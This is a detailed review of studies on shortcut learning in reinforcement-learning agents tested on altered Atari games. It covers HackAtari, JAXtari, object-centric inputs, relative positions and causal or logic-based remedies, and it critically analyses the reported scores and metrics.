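Pong is one of the simplest Atari games, and the opponent's position is a very good guide to where the ball is. Agents might rely on a shortcut in Pong but still play other games sensibly. To test this, researchers ran trained agents on altered versions of many games without retraining them. Scores usually fell, often to the level of random play, although some agents coped well and a few did far better than before.

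A lower score is harder to interpret in these games than in Pong, where researchers had a specific cue in mind before they ran the test. In most of the other games, nobody has identified a cue, and the lower score is the only evidence that the agent relied on one. But an agent can also lose points because the variant is harder, because the picture is unfamiliar, or because the edit removed a source of points.

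### A small comparison in 2024

The Lazy Enemy scores in *HackAtari* come from a comparison of nine variants of eight games. Delfosse and colleagues tested PPO agents trained on the original games, PPO agents trained on the variants, and people who had practised the originals until they felt comfortable. The table shows six of the variants.

| Game and variant | PPO, original game | PPO, variant | PPO trained on the variant | People, original game | People, variant |
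|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing, one arm disabled | 90.9 | 1.9 | 82.2 | 0.6 | −12.8 |
| Freeway, cars in columns | 31.4 | 20.4 | 29.1 | 21.7 | 22.4 |
| Freeway, black cars | 31.4 | 24.6 | 32.7 | 21.7 | 29.3 |
| Frostbite, ice standing still | 313 | 265 | 991 | 4,916 | 29,360 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 2,312 | 456 | 2,228 | 4,592 | 6,149 |
| Space Invaders, no shields | 724 | 496 | 1,181 | 640 | 726 |

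The agents trained on the variants serve as a control. They did about as well in the new maze and among the black cars as the other agents did in the original games, so the edits had not made those games unplayable.

One-armed Boxing is a poor test for shortcuts because people did worse too. Frostbite is a poor test because the PPO agents had barely learned the game, in which the player hops across moving ice floes to collect blocks for an igloo. They scored 313 points, compared with almost 5,000 for people, so their performance had little room to drop.

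In Ms. Pac-Man, a more informative case, the agents lost 80% of their score when the walls moved. Delfosse and colleagues conclude that the agents were following a remembered pattern instead of navigating. That seems likely, though an agent trained almost entirely in one maze doesn't need to learn anything more general.

The human averages are rough, since each person played for only five minutes and the spread for the altered Frostbite is 19,120 points. The team said in the paper that a broader user study was under way.

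### Six agents and 17 games

Blüml and colleagues published the larger test in 2025. They used the same six pixel agents as in their Pong experiment, running them on 17 games with one to four variants each. Their results list 32 variants, although the main text also gives the number as 30. C51 agents were available for only 12 of the games.

Each agent played 30 games of every version, ten with each of three random seeds. Sticky actions were on, and each game began with up to 30 idle moves to vary the starting situation. The agents did not train on any variant.

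Farebrother and colleagues showed in 2018 that DQN agents do badly on harder versions of their games, but a person might do badly on those too. The team therefore chose simplified versions. If an agent's score falls on an easier game, difficulty is unlikely to be the reason, although unfamiliarity could be.

To compare games with very different scores, the team calculated the performance change:

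PC = ((S_variant − R_variant) − (S_original − R_original)) / |S_original − R_original|

S is the agent's score and R is the score of a random player on the same version of the game. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. When the paddle and the ball turned red, PPO's score went from 391 to 4. The random player scored 1.31 in the original and 1.00 in the variant, so

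PC = ((4 − 1.00) − (391 − 1.31)) / (391 − 1.31) = (3.00 − 389.69) / 389.69 ≈ −0.99

PPO therefore lost 99% of its advantage over random play. A result of 0 means no change, −1 means that the agent does only as well as random play on the variant, and anything lower means that it does worse. In River Raid, a change of colours cut PPO's score from 16,186 to 368, while the random player still scored 1,476, which gives a result of about −1.08.

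Subtracting the random scores matters when an edit changes how many points are available. In Asterix, the player collects objects that cross the screen. One variant replaces Asterix with Obelix, and the random player's score rises from 219 to 2,063. PPO's score falls 35%, from 8,588 to 5,594, but its performance change is −58% because points are much easier to get in the variant.

The measure can also mislead when the random score is unusual. In Bowling, the team's random player averaged 63, compared with 23 in earlier research. DQN scored only 34, below random play. When an edit moved the bowler to the right, DQN's score rose to 36 and the random player's fell to 24. By the formula, this is a 140% improvement. With the older random score for the original game, it would be about 8%.

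### Where the agents failed

The average score fell by more than half in 107 of the 181 pairings of an agent with a variant, or 59%. DQN had the most falls of this size, on 22 of its 32 variants. Among the agents tested on all 32 variants, IMPALA had the fewest, with 15.

The human-normalized scores, on which 1 matches an expert, show a similar pattern. IMPALA's typical score fell by about 0.5, and the other agents' fell by between 1.0 and 1.4. IMPALA still scored above the expert on average. The team is right that every agent's performance drops significantly, but that statement leaves out the large difference between IMPALA and the other agents.

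The table shows scores on the original game and then on the variant for three of the agents.

| Game and variant | DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing, agent's boxer red | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 |
| Boxing, boxers swap places | 92 → 47 | 99 → 57 | 94 → 94 |
| Breakout, all bricks red | 123 → 144 | 391 → 413 | 303 → 247 |
| Breakout, paddle and ball red | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
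| Freeway, cars stopped | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 |
| Freeway, cars stopped at the edge | 27 → 6 | 31 → 39 | 33 → 11 |
| Frostbite, ice aligned and still | 5,431 → 198 | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 |
| Space Invaders, shields moved 1 pixel | 4,173 → 1,314 | 1,406 → 1,533 | 11,514 → 10,415 |
| Space Invaders, shields moved 3 pixels | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 |
| StarGunner, flying enemies still | 59,269 → 235,031 | 29,288 → 4,244 | 166,881 → 878,106 |

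In Boxing, all six agents went from winning comfortably to losing narrowly when their own boxer turned red, although the opponent, rules and scoring stayed the same. A random player scores about 1 in this game, so none of the agents still did better than random play. They had presumably learned to recognise their boxer by its brightness, which never changed in training. A person can identify their boxer by pressing the joystick and seeing which one moves.

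The two Breakout variants suggest that a new colour does not always make the agents play worse. PPO and DQN did slightly better with red bricks, but could hardly hit the ball when it and the paddle were red. C51 and i-DQN lost points in both variants.

These agents see the game in grey, so a colour that stands out to a person may almost match the background for them. An agent would then fail because it couldn't see its boxer or the ball, not because it was using the wrong cue. Training a new agent on the recoloured game would help to rule this out. *HackAtari* did so for the black cars in Freeway, where the new agents played well, but nobody has reported the same check for the red boxer or the red ball.

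In Space Invaders, DQN lost about 90% of its score after a three-pixel shift, a result that is harder to attribute to the visibility of the change. Three pixels is less than 2% of the screen's width, and only about a pixel and a half after preprocessing. Blüml and colleagues remark that people often don't notice the change. DQN may have learned to shoot from a particular spot beside a shield, but the team did not test this.

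IMPALA's score in the same variant fell by 28%, from 11,514 to 8,252. The confidence intervals overlap (5,439 to 19,878 and 4,306 to 13,849), so the fall could be due to chance. PPO's intervals also overlap.

With the cars in Freeway stopped, DQN, C51 and i-DQN typically failed to get the chicken across even once per game, although it only had to keep going up. An agent that waits for nearby cars to pass would fail in this way, because stopped cars never pass.

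But the result depends on where the cars stop. PPO and MDQN made about 40 crossings per game when the cars stood at the edge, apparently of the screen, and fewer than 10 when they stood elsewhere. IMPALA did the reverse. A rule about waiting for cars could explain one agent's results, but not the results of all three. The agents seem to respond to particular arrangements of cars, in ways that differ by algorithm.

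A third edit stops one car at random, and all six agents scored between 16 and 24 with it. The edit itself may be limiting them, since such different agents scored so similarly. A car that stops directly in the chicken's path would also block a human player.

### Where the agents did better

In StarGunner, the player shoots down enemy ships while avoiding bombs. When the flying enemies were frozen in place, which made the game easier, DQN scored 4 times as much as before, IMPALA more than 5 times and MDQN 3 times. PPO lost 86% of its score on the same variant.

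IMPALA's score also rose from 3,543 to 240,218 when it played as Obelix in Asterix, and C51's rose from 7,766 to 81,812. Even the random player's score rose tenfold, but DQN's fell by more than half.

In four variants, no agent lost half its score. Two were in Bowling, and the other two froze the bomber and the mountains in StarGunner. The results therefore do not show that every change to a game ruins a trained agent. They also do not divide the agents into robust and fragile ones, since even IMPALA fell to zero in Frostbite and lost its whole advantage in Boxing.

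Blüml and colleagues conclude that agents consistently rely on shortcuts, whatever the algorithm, though "often" would fit the scores better than "consistently". For most of these games, the scores show that an agent depends on something the edit changed, but they don't identify what.

### The human players

To check that the variants were simplifications, the team had people play 15 of them, each from a different game. They recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The participants spoke English and were 18 to 73 years old, with a mean age of 33. The researchers avoided professional gamers, who might do well on any new game and so reveal little about how ordinary players adapt.

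Each person played only one game, in a web browser:

1. They read a description of the game, including its aim, its controls and how it awards points.
2. They practised the original for 10 to 15 minutes.
3. They played the original for 15 minutes while the researchers recorded their scores.
4. They played the variant for another 15 minutes.

Participants received £7 plus a bonus of up to £3 based on their scores in both recorded phases. Of the 160 people who finished, the team excluded those who had clearly stopped playing or had technical trouble. The paper gives the number of remaining participants as both 128 and 134, and either figure means only eight or nine people per game.

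The next table leaves out Pong and Kangaroo, where people also improved. The last column shows the highest score among the six pixel agents on the same variant.

| Game and variant | People, original | People, variant | Best agent, variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amidar, player is a paint roller | 115 | 360 | 529 |
| Asterix, player is Obelix | 1,358 | 20,384 | 240,218 |
| Bank Heist, two extra police cars | 269 | 242 | 0 |
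| Bowling, only the top two pins | 110 | 192 | 181 |
| Boxing, player's boxer red | −2.8 | −0.9 | −1 |
| Breakout, paddle and ball red | 8.4 | 10.3 | 76 |
| Freeway, cars stopped | 17.7 | 35.8 | 35 |
| Frostbite, ice aligned and still | 1,373 | 7,540 | 198 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 997 | 674 | 1,412 |
| River Raid, firing restricted | 2,407 | 13,223 | 1,656 |
| Seaquest, no enemies | 2,626 | 12,192 | 1,392 |
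| Space Invaders, shields moved 3 pixels | 238 | 287 | 8,252 |
| StarGunner, no mountains | 2,436 | 2,937 | 171,169 |

People improved on all of the 15 variants except Bank Heist and Ms. Pac-Man. In Bank Heist, the player robs banks and escapes from the police, and the edit turns two of the banks into police cars, which does not obviously make the game easier. People's performance fell by only 5%, while all five agents tested on this variant fell to zero. In the new Ms. Pac-Man maze, people's performance fell by 37%, compared with 98% for PPO.

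The agents did worst relative to people in Frostbite and River Raid, where people with less than an hour's experience scored many times as much as agents with the equivalent of 39 days of play. But in Space Invaders, DQN still beat the average person after losing nine-tenths of its score. A large performance change means that an agent has lost most of what it could do, but a very strong agent can still be better than a beginner after such a loss.

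The human scores are better evidence about the variants than about how people adapt. Everyone played the original first and had practised for about half an hour before reaching the variant, which may explain some of their improvement. They could also keep learning during their 15 minutes on the variant, whereas the agents could not. A fairer comparison would use only each person's first few minutes or have half the participants play the variant first.

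Several of the gains are also too small to be reliable individually, because so few people played each game. In Breakout, for instance, the intervals overlap, at 3 to 14 for the original and 4 to 19 for the variant. The safest conclusion is that most of these edits did not make the games noticeably harder for people.

That reading covers 15 of the 32 variants. The other 17 were not tested with human players, and some of them may not be simplifications. In James Bond, an edit makes the player's shots go straight up instead of diagonally. Every agent lost more than half its score, but a person who had practised with diagonal shots might miss a lot too.

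### When an edit removes the points

Perhaps the most serious objection to the study concerns Seaquest, where removing the enemies also removes the points for shooting them. C51's score fell from 123,623 to 0, but because the agent could no longer earn its usual points, the drop does not show that it had relied on a misleading cue.

The 2024 experiments support the objection, since PPO agents could not learn this variant when they trained on it. Agents also failed to learn a version of Donkey Kong without barrels, scoring 0 even after training on it. People reached the 50,000-point limit the researchers had set for it.

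Blüml and colleagues can reply that people's scores in Seaquest rose from 2,626 to 12,192 when the enemies were removed. Players could still score plenty of points by rescuing divers, the game's intended goal. The increase shows that the variant is easier for people. It also suggests that the agents' scores reflect a real gap in their abilities, since they had learned to shoot but not to rescue.

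But people had read a description of the game's aim and scoring before they started, an advantage unrelated to how they learn from experience. The agents had only the rewards, which favoured shooting in the original game. An agent that does what earned the most reward in training, and fails when that no longer works, has a narrow skill, and calling this a shortcut uses the term too broadly.

One could separate the two by counting only the points for rescued divers in both versions. If an agent earned 1,000 points that way in the original and none in the variant, its rescues must have depended on the enemies somehow. If it earned none in either, its behaviour may not have changed. Three of the agents scored something without enemies (MDQN did best, with 1,392), so there would be some points to count.

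A River Raid variant has a similar problem. Shooting a fuel depot normally earns points, but in this version it loses the player 80 points. PPO's score halved. The agent had no way to know or learn the new rule, so the penalty on its old behaviour accounts for much of the drop.

The objection affects a minority of the results. Five variants clearly remove, restrict or penalize a source of points: the ones just described in Seaquest and River Raid, the River Raid variant with restricted firing, the Bank Heist variant with extra police cars, and the Kangaroo variant without enemies. Without these five, the score fell by more than half in 52% of pairings, compared with 59% when they are included.

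The doubt about missing rewards does not apply to the five variants that change only colours, because they leave every source of points in place. Scores fell by more than half in 19 of the 29 pairings with these variants. The doubt about what a grey image shows still applies to them.

### Rewriting the games: JAXtari

Researchers can test only some changes by editing a game's memory. They can remove the monkeys from Kangaroo but not move its ladders, because the ladders' positions are part of the cartridge. In *JAXtari*, Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) instead rewrote 45 Atari games from scratch in JAX, a Python library whose programs can run on graphics processors. These versions use no emulator or original game code, and anyone can open a game's file and change a rule.

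This makes several new kinds of variant possible. A researcher can move the ladders, replace an object's picture, or turn a bonus into a penalty. One example in the paper swaps the coconuts in Kangaroo for slightly larger fireballs, which would test whether an agent that dodges coconuts has learned to dodge dangerous objects in general. (HackAtari could already change rewards.)

Researchers can make a change in one of two places. An internal modification replaces part of the game's code before the game starts, for example the function that controls the monkeys. A post-step modification lets the game take its normal step and then corrects the result, much as HackAtari does with memory. The difference is that the quantities have names, so nobody has to work out which of 128 bytes holds the opponent's paddle. Lazy Enemy now takes one line:

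```
env = jaxtari.make("pong", mods=["lazy_enemy"])
```

The games also run much faster. A graphics processor can run thousands of copies at once, and with pixel input the games averaged about five times the speed of the fastest emulator-based software. PPO agents that played 2,048 copies in parallel completed 100 million steps in 32 minutes on average. The PPO agents in *HackAtari* each took five to seven hours to complete a tenth as many steps. A researcher who suspects a shortcut can now train an agent, test it and try a correction in one day.

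### Zero-shot results on 15 games

Delfosse and colleagues repeated the basic experiment on 15 of the rewritten games. They trained PPO agents for 10 million steps with three random seeds, then tested them on the available variants without retraining. Performance fell in most cases, including on simplified variants, and rarely improved. In several games, swapping the pictures of objects ruined a pixel agent's play even though the rules stayed the same.

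They plot the performance change for each game and variant but don't print the underlying scores, so individual results are hard to compare with those of 2025. The results still broadly agree, even with newly trained agents and entirely different software, so a fault in HackAtari's memory edits cannot be the general explanation for why agents fail on altered games.

The new results are weaker evidence of shortcuts than the old ones, because the study had no human players and some of its variants would be harder for a person than the original game. In Beam Rider, a space shooting game, one variant doubles the enemies' speed and another hides the top two-thirds of the screen behind fog. Delfosse and colleagues accept that some modifications change the difficulty or the best strategy, and recommend reporting different kinds of variant separately.

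The agents also trained without sticky actions. Up to 30 idle moves at the start of each game added some variety, but an agent can settle into a fixed routine more easily than it could with sticky actions. Some of the drops in performance may have come more from a small change disrupting such a routine than from a misleading cue.

### Training on many variants

So far, researchers have mostly used variants to test agents that had never seen them. JAXtari also makes it practical to train agents on variants. In domain randomization, the software changes the game's appearance or rules at random throughout training, so the agent cannot rely on anything that varies.

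In Pong, the opponent might play normally in one game, stand still in the next and move at random in a third. Its paddle would then be a poor predictor of the ball's position, and an agent that followed the paddle would lose points during training. Training would therefore favor following the ball, which it does not do in the original game. HackAtari could make similar changes, but the emulator made large experiments slow.

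Delfosse and colleagues propose this use but have not tested it. It may not work, because randomization only discourages an agent from relying on features that someone thought to vary, and the Pong cue went unnoticed for years in the most popular benchmark. An agent could also learn to handle every variant in its training without learning a rule that works on others. A convincing test would exclude some variants from training, preferably ones that change a different part of the game than the training variants do.

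### Limits of a copy

JAXtari's games behave like the originals, but timing, collisions and random events can differ slightly. The researchers say these differences prevent an agent trained in one version from simply playing in the other, so the DQN and IMPALA agents from the 2025 study cannot be tested on JAXtari's new variants, and someone would have to train new ones.

To check the copies, the team used language models as well as people:

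1. A language model wrote a list of each game's rules from the official documentation and old manuals.
2. A second model looked for each rule in the new code, and flagged any code that matched no rule.
3. People checked the results and played the two versions side by side.
4. PPO agents trained on both versions, and the researchers compared their progress.

In Frostbite, reversing the direction of the ice normally removes a block from the player's igloo. The second model flagged an undocumented exception in the new code, which removed no block once the igloo was complete. A person then confirmed that the original game does the same.

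PPO's learning curves had similar shapes in the two versions, and its final scores were of the same order of magnitude. That is a loose standard, since such scores can still differ several-fold. JAXtari also offers only 45 games, fewer than the 57 researchers usually test on, and some of them, including Amidar and Asterix, have no variants yet.

For work on shortcuts, the main risk is that a quirk of the original game is missing from both the manual and the new code. Neither model would detect the omission, so a person would have to notice it while playing. Shortcuts can depend on such quirks. For example, a Pong manual is unlikely to explain how far the opponent's paddle lags behind the ball, but that lag determines how useful the paddle is as a cue. Researchers could quickly check the lag by recording the heights of the paddle and ball in JAXtari's Pong and comparing their correlation with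 the 99.6% measured in the original.

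## Do object-based inputs prevent shortcuts? Evidence from 2025 and 2026

In their 2025 study, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues tested whether agents avoid shortcuts when they receive a description of the objects instead of the screen's pixels. They ran six of these object-centric agents on the same altered games as the pixel agents. Changes of colour did not affect most of the six, but all of them did much worse on many variants that changed how a game plays. In Pong, the agent that received a plain list of coordinates did worse against the motionless opponent than any of the pixel agents.

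### Six descriptions of one frame

The six inputs differ in how much of the picture they keep. In the invented Pong frame from earlier, the ball is at (100, 38), the opponent's paddle is at (16, 41) and the agent's paddle is at (140, 114), where a smaller second number means a higher position.

| Input | What the agent receives | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Object mask | The screen image, black except for a box around each object | The background |
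| Binary mask | The same boxes, all filled with white | Also colours, shapes and types of object |
| Class mask | The same boxes, with one shade for each type of object | Background, colours and shapes |
| Planes | One black-and-white image per type: one shows only the ball, another only the opponent's paddle, and so on | Background, colours and shapes |
| Coordinate list | Numbers for each object's type, position and box, such as "ball, 100, 38" | The picture |
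| SCoBot | Relations, such as "ball 76 higher than the agent's paddle, opponent 73 higher" | The picture, and any relation that nobody included |

The masks and planes are images, so they can go into the same kind of network as ordinary pixels. Such a network slides small filters across the image, which makes it fairly easy to recognise a ball just above a paddle wherever they are. In *Balancing Abstraction and Spatial Relationships for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues present masking as a way to simplify the input while keeping the objects' positions. Planes are an older idea. In *Investigating Simple Object Representations in Model-Free Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Davidson (2020) gave an agent playing Frostbite one such image per type of object.

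Discarding information about objects can lower an agent's score. In Asterix, the player must collect some objects and avoid others, but a binary mask turns them all into white boxes. The agent with binary masks scored 171, less than the random player's 219. Agents scored 4,181 with class masks and 91,753 with planes.

### The scores

All six agents learned with PPO, so the table compares them with the PPO pixel agent. Each cell gives the score on the original game and then on the variant.

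| Game and variant | Pixels | Object masks | Binary masks | Class masks | Planes | Coordinate list | SCoBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing, agent's boxer red | 99 → −1 | 94 → 80 | 96 → 96 | 94 → 95 | 97 → 96 | 87 → 87 | 51 → 51 |
| Boxing, boxers swap places | 99 → 57 | 94 → −53 | 96 → −65 | 94 → 29 | 97 → 37 | 87 → −35 | 51 → 63 |
| Bowling, bowler moved right | 67 → 63 | 65 → 63 | 70 → 67 | 64 → 62 | 99 → 84 | 99 → 0 | 51 → 51 |
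| Breakout, paddle and ball red | 391 → 4 | 216 → 99 | 259 → 256 | 222 → 216 | 371 → 390 | 38 → 38 | 21 → 21 |
| Freeway, cars stopped | 31 → 8 | 33 → 0 | 33 → 0 | 32 → 32 | 33 → 19 | 31 → 0 | 30 → 41 |
| Freeway, cars stopped at the edge | 31 → 39 | 33 → 0 | 33 → 0 | 32 → 7 | 33 → 22 | 31 → 0 | 30 → 41 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 7,225 → 357 | 5,195 → 281 | 4,227 → 548 | 4,313 → 378 | 6,211 → 294 | 4,583 → 210 | 3,620 → 90 |
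| Pong, Lazy Enemy | 18 → −15 | 18 → 12 | 19 → 12 | 19 → 3 | 19 → 17 | 19 → −20 | 16 → 17 |
| Space Invaders, shields moved 3 pixels | 1,406 → 1,158 | 688 → 469 | 826 → 589 | 554 → 288 | 1,557 → 1,555 | 278 → 239 | 335 → 266 |

Over the whole set of variants, the pixel agent's score fell by more than half on 18 of 32. The agent with the coordinate list did no better, also with 18. The other counts were 12 of 31 for object masks, 13 of 31 for binary masks, 11 of 31 for class masks and for planes, and 10 of 32 for SCoBots. (The mask and plane agents did not play James Bond.)

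The agents with masks and planes trained for 40 million frames, while the pixel agent trained for 200 million, so their raw scores are hard to compare. The difference could also affect robustness in either direction. An agent with less training has had less time to learn the game, but also less time to settle into a narrow trick, as Weitkamp and colleagues' Pong agent did when it trained longer.

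### Colour changes

Five of the variants change only colours. On these, the agents with binary masks, class masks, planes, coordinates and relations scored about the same as before. The River Raid colour scheme that ruined the pixel agent's play hardly affected the agent with planes, whose score went from 7,990 to 8,042.

This protection comes from the input, so the agent doesn't have to learn it. A white box around a red boxer is identical to a white box around a white one, so the network receives the same numbers in both versions of the game. Object masks keep the original shades inside the boxes, and the agent that used them was the only one of the six that did worse with new colours. It lost more than half its score in Breakout when the paddle and ball turned red, and almost a third in Freeway when the cars turned black.

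The protection also depends on the software that finds the objects. The stable scores suggest that the software read their positions from the console's memory, where a new colour makes no difference. A detector that looked for particular colours on the screen, as OCAtari's vision method does, could lose track of a repainted boxer, and the agent would then fail for a different reason.

### Changes to how a game plays

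In Freeway, two of the mask agents and the agent with coordinates stopped scoring in both versions with stationary cars, regardless of where the cars stopped. Their inputs included each car's exact position, so they had the information they needed to walk through the gaps. They had presumably learned when to move by training on traffic that never stopped, and a cleaner description of that traffic would not have taught them to cross between stopped cars. The SCoBots made 41 crossings in each of these versions, 11 more than in the original game.

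Bowling shows a weakness specific to lists of coordinates. When an edit moved the bowler to the right, the score of the agent that received such a list fell from 99 to 0, while the pixel agent's score barely changed. A network that receives absolute positions has to learn what to do at each position separately, and the bowler had always started in the same place. The SCoBots, whose relations include distances between objects, scored 51 in both versions.

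In the Boxing variant where the fighters swap places, masks did more harm than good. A binary mask shows both boxers as white boxes, so an agent may have to rely on starting positions to tell which boxer it controls. That would explain why the score with binary masks fell from 96 to −65, and why it fell less with class masks and planes, which distinguish the boxers. But it doesn't explain why agents with object masks scored −53, since those masks preserve the boxers' different shades. The intervals are very wide (−77 to −11 for object masks), so some of the differences may be due to chance.

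Every agent failed in the new Ms. Pac-Man maze. The SCoBots scored 90 there and in two other mazes, with 95% intervals of zero width. Since a dot is worth 10 points, the agent probably ate nine dots along a memorized route and then got stuck. All six agents also scored 0 in Seaquest without enemies, although that variant removes most of the available points.

### The smallest fall belongs to a weak player

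Blüml, Tatai and colleagues report that SCoBots had the smallest average fall in score, about 20%, across the 15 variants that people also played. Few of the individual results are close to that average. The SCoBots kept at least 79% of their score or improved it on nine variants, and lost at least 85% on five. The remaining variant was in Kangaroo, where their score could not fall because they scored 0 in the original game.

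Low scores before the edits account for part of the apparent robustness. In six of the nine games where the SCoBots held up well, their score in the unedited game was less than two-fifths of the pixel agent's. In Breakout they scored 21 both before and after the edit, while the pixel agent started at 391. In River Raid they started at 2,230, not far above the random player's 1,534. An agent that has learned little about a game has also learned few shortcuts, and its crude strategy may survive an edit that would ruin a more sophisticated one.

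Pong and Freeway are the exceptions. The SCoBots have a real advantage in both games, since they started close to the pixel agent and then beat it easily on the variants.

The agents can also be compared by their scores on the 15 variants instead of by how far those scores fell. The SCoBots had a higher average than the pixel agent on seven variants, a lower one on six and the same on two. The agent with planes scored higher than the pixel agent on 11, lower on one and the same on three. It had also matched or beaten the pixel agent in 9 of 16 original games, with a fifth of the training. Planes therefore look like the more useful input for someone who wants an agent that plays well, even though the SCoBots had the smaller relative fall.

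### The opponent is still in the list

The agent that received coordinates won the original Pong by 19 points but lost to the motionless opponent by 20. Its input included the ball's exact position, so it can't have lost because it had trouble detecting the ball.

Replacing pixels with an object list does not remove the cause of the Pong shortcut, because the opponent's paddle still stays close to the ball's height. In the invented frame, the list gives a height of 38 for the ball and 41 for the opponent. On the next frame, both numbers change by nearly the same amount, so a network that follows the opponent's height earns almost the same rewards as one that follows the ball's. Dillies and colleagues (2025), in *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model*, make this point about object-based reasoning in general, using the Pong paddle as their example.

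A score of −20 is lower than this explanation predicts. An agent that matched the opponent's height would still return the flattest shots, as the pixel agents may have done when they lost by about 15. The list covers two consecutive frames, so it also encodes the opponent's speed. During training, the opponent would rarely have stood still while the ball moved up or down, so these unfamiliar inputs may have made the agent's decisions even worse.

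The results for masks and planes are harder to explain. These inputs show the opponent's paddle just as clearly as the list does, yet all four agents that used them beat Lazy Enemy, by margins from 3 to 17. So an agent that can see the opponent's paddle doesn't always use it.

Shorter training is a possible but weak explanation, because the pixel agents in *HackAtari* had only 10 million frames of practice and still lost by 12.6. A better explanation is that the ball is easier to see. On the grey, shrunken screen the ball is a speck, and it can flicker. A mask turns it into a solid box on a black background, and a plane gives it an image to itself. Neuwirth and Riley had suspected in 2021 that agents rely on the paddle when the ball is hard to see, and the agent with planes did best of the four. But the coordinate list makes the ball at least as easy to find, and the agent that used it did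 worst. Perhaps the ball has to be easy to detect and the network also has to be of a kind that readily compares the positions of nearby objects.

Researchers could check the first part by training new agents on planes where the ball is smaller or vanishes on some frames. If these agents lost to Lazy Enemy while agents that could see the ball clearly won, the ball's visibility would be the likely cause.

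The SCoBots' win by 17 needs a different explanation. In 2024, SCoBots that received the opponent's position could not return the ball once the opponent was invisible, while pruned SCoBots could. The SCoBots in the 2025 comparison were therefore probably pruned. If so, they succeeded because a person had removed the opponent from their input.

### Object channels in 2026

*Do Object Channels Improve Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning?* (Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues, 2026) examines planes, which it calls "object channels", more systematically. These are images that line up with the original screen and mark where each kind of object is. The approach grew out of earlier work on masks such as *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (2025), which tested its agents on the original games and on versions with altered colours, displaced objects and changed enemy behaviour.

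The researchers again tested trained agents on altered Atari games without retraining them. Object channels made the agents substantially more robust, and the agents' scores on the original games stayed competitive. Agents given both the channels and the raw pixels were also more robust than agents given pixels alone, and they learned from fewer frames.

Adding the pixels back restores details that the channels leave out, such as the walls of a maze, but it also restores the colours and backgrounds that an agent could misuse. The comparison with pixels alone shows that a network given both kinds of input makes some use of the objects, but not that it ignores details in the pixels that could mislead it. Training doesn't discourage the network from using those details as long as they remain reliable.

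### Positions relative to the player

The Bowling result suggests another remedy, which is to describe where objects are in relation to the player. Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, do this by choosing one object as an anchor, usually the one the player controls, and subtracting its position and velocity from those of every other object:

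relative position = object's position − anchor's position

In the invented Pong frame, the anchor is the agent's paddle at (140, 114). The ball's entry becomes (−40, −76) and the opponent's becomes (−124, −73). If the whole scene moved 10 pixels to the right, these numbers would stay the same, so the agent would choose the same action without extra training. In Asterix, an object 5 pixels to the player's right has the same description on every platform, so the agent has to learn how to reach it only once.

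The researchers fed these numbers to a transformer, a type of network that can take in any number of objects in any order and weigh them against one another. They compared this system, called ORBiT, with an identical network that received absolute positions. Both trained on 13 Atari games for 40 million frames, with five random seeds. The table gives human-normalized scores, where 1 matches the human reference player, for both networks and for a simpler one with no transformer.

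| Agent | Absolute positions | Relative positions |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.54 | 1.10 |
| Simpler network | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Pixel agent | 0.69 | not applicable |

When given absolute positions, both object-based agents did worse than the pixel agent, even though their information was much cleaner. This fits the coordinate list's poor starting scores in several games of the 2025 study, such as 38 points in Breakout.

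Derstroff and colleagues then ran the trained agents on HackAtari variants. ORBiT lost 4% of its score, compared with 30% for the same transformer with absolute positions. This is far better than anything in the 2025 comparison, but the two sets of results use different measures. The share of the score that an agent retains is here

(variant score − lowest possible score) / (original score − lowest possible score)

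The formula doesn't subtract what a random player would earn on each version, so it gives a higher result when an edit makes points easier to get. By this formula, the PPO pixel agent that played as Obelix in Asterix retained 65% of its score, although its advantage over random play fell by 58%. An average also depends heavily on which games and variants it includes, as the SCoBots' 20% shows.

Relative positions solve a different problem from the one in Pong. Subtracting the height of the agent's paddle from the ball's height and the opponent's height leaves the two as closely linked as before. For example, heights of 38 and 41 become −76 and −73. The subtraction also makes the opponent easier to copy, because the second number is now the distance the agent has to move. This is the same comparison between the paddles that first caught the attention of the SCoBots' designers. Agents can therefore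 have a low average loss across many games and still have a large loss on Lazy Enemy.

Someone also has to know the game well enough to choose a suitable anchor, much as someone had to know Pong well enough to remove the opponent. In simulated table football, where the agent controls eleven figures, the researchers used the ball as the anchor instead. Of 50,000 goals, ORBiT conceded only 73 to the version with absolute positions. In a simple chasing game of their own, where the agent has to catch one target and ignore others, ORBiT made 22.4 catches in 500 steps and its counterpart made 1.8. When they varied the anchor in this game, they found that the gains depend on choosing one that is relevant to the agent's decisions.

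### Learning what causes what

Dillies and colleagues want agents to find such facts for themselves. Their Causal Object-centric Model Extraction Tool (COMET) is meant to work out a game's causal structure from its objects. They argue that an agent with a model of this structure could overcome shortcuts without a person pointing them out.

Pong shows why this might work. Away from the walls and paddles, the ball's next height is simply

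next height = current height + vertical speed

The opponent's height does not appear in the formula, but the opponent's next height depends on where the ball is. Requiring a model to predict both objects exactly favors learning that the influence runs from the ball to the paddle. A 4-pixel error in the ball's position hardly affects a Pong agent's rewards, but it counts as an error for a model whose only task is prediction.

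A model with the right direction of influence doesn't automatically stop an agent from using the shortcut. A thermometer doesn't cause the weather, but reading it is still a sensible way to decide whether to wear a coat, and the opponent's paddle is similarly useful as long as the game stays the same. To benefit from the causal model, the agent has to plan with it, by predicting where the ball will arrive and moving there. An agent that receives the model's output as an extra input and learns only from rewards could keep relying on the paddle. The model would also have to remain correct in the altered game. Lazy Enemy changes the rule for the opponent but not the rule for the ball, so a planner that uses only the ball's rule should be unaffected.

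### Rules written in logic

BlendRL, which Shindo, Delfosse and colleagues published in 2025, takes a different approach by combining a neural network with weighted logical rules that a person can read. A rule for Kangaroo might make the agent go right if it is to the left of a ladder. For each condition, such as "left of", a function uses the objects' positions to calculate how true the condition is. PPO trains the rules' weights together with the network.

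The rules and the neural network are supposed to compensate for each other's weaknesses. TU Darmstadt's *Current RL agents consistently learn shortcuts* describes a case in which a language model wrote the rules without the information that the player could shoot enemies. The neural network could take over in threatening situations and do the shooting.

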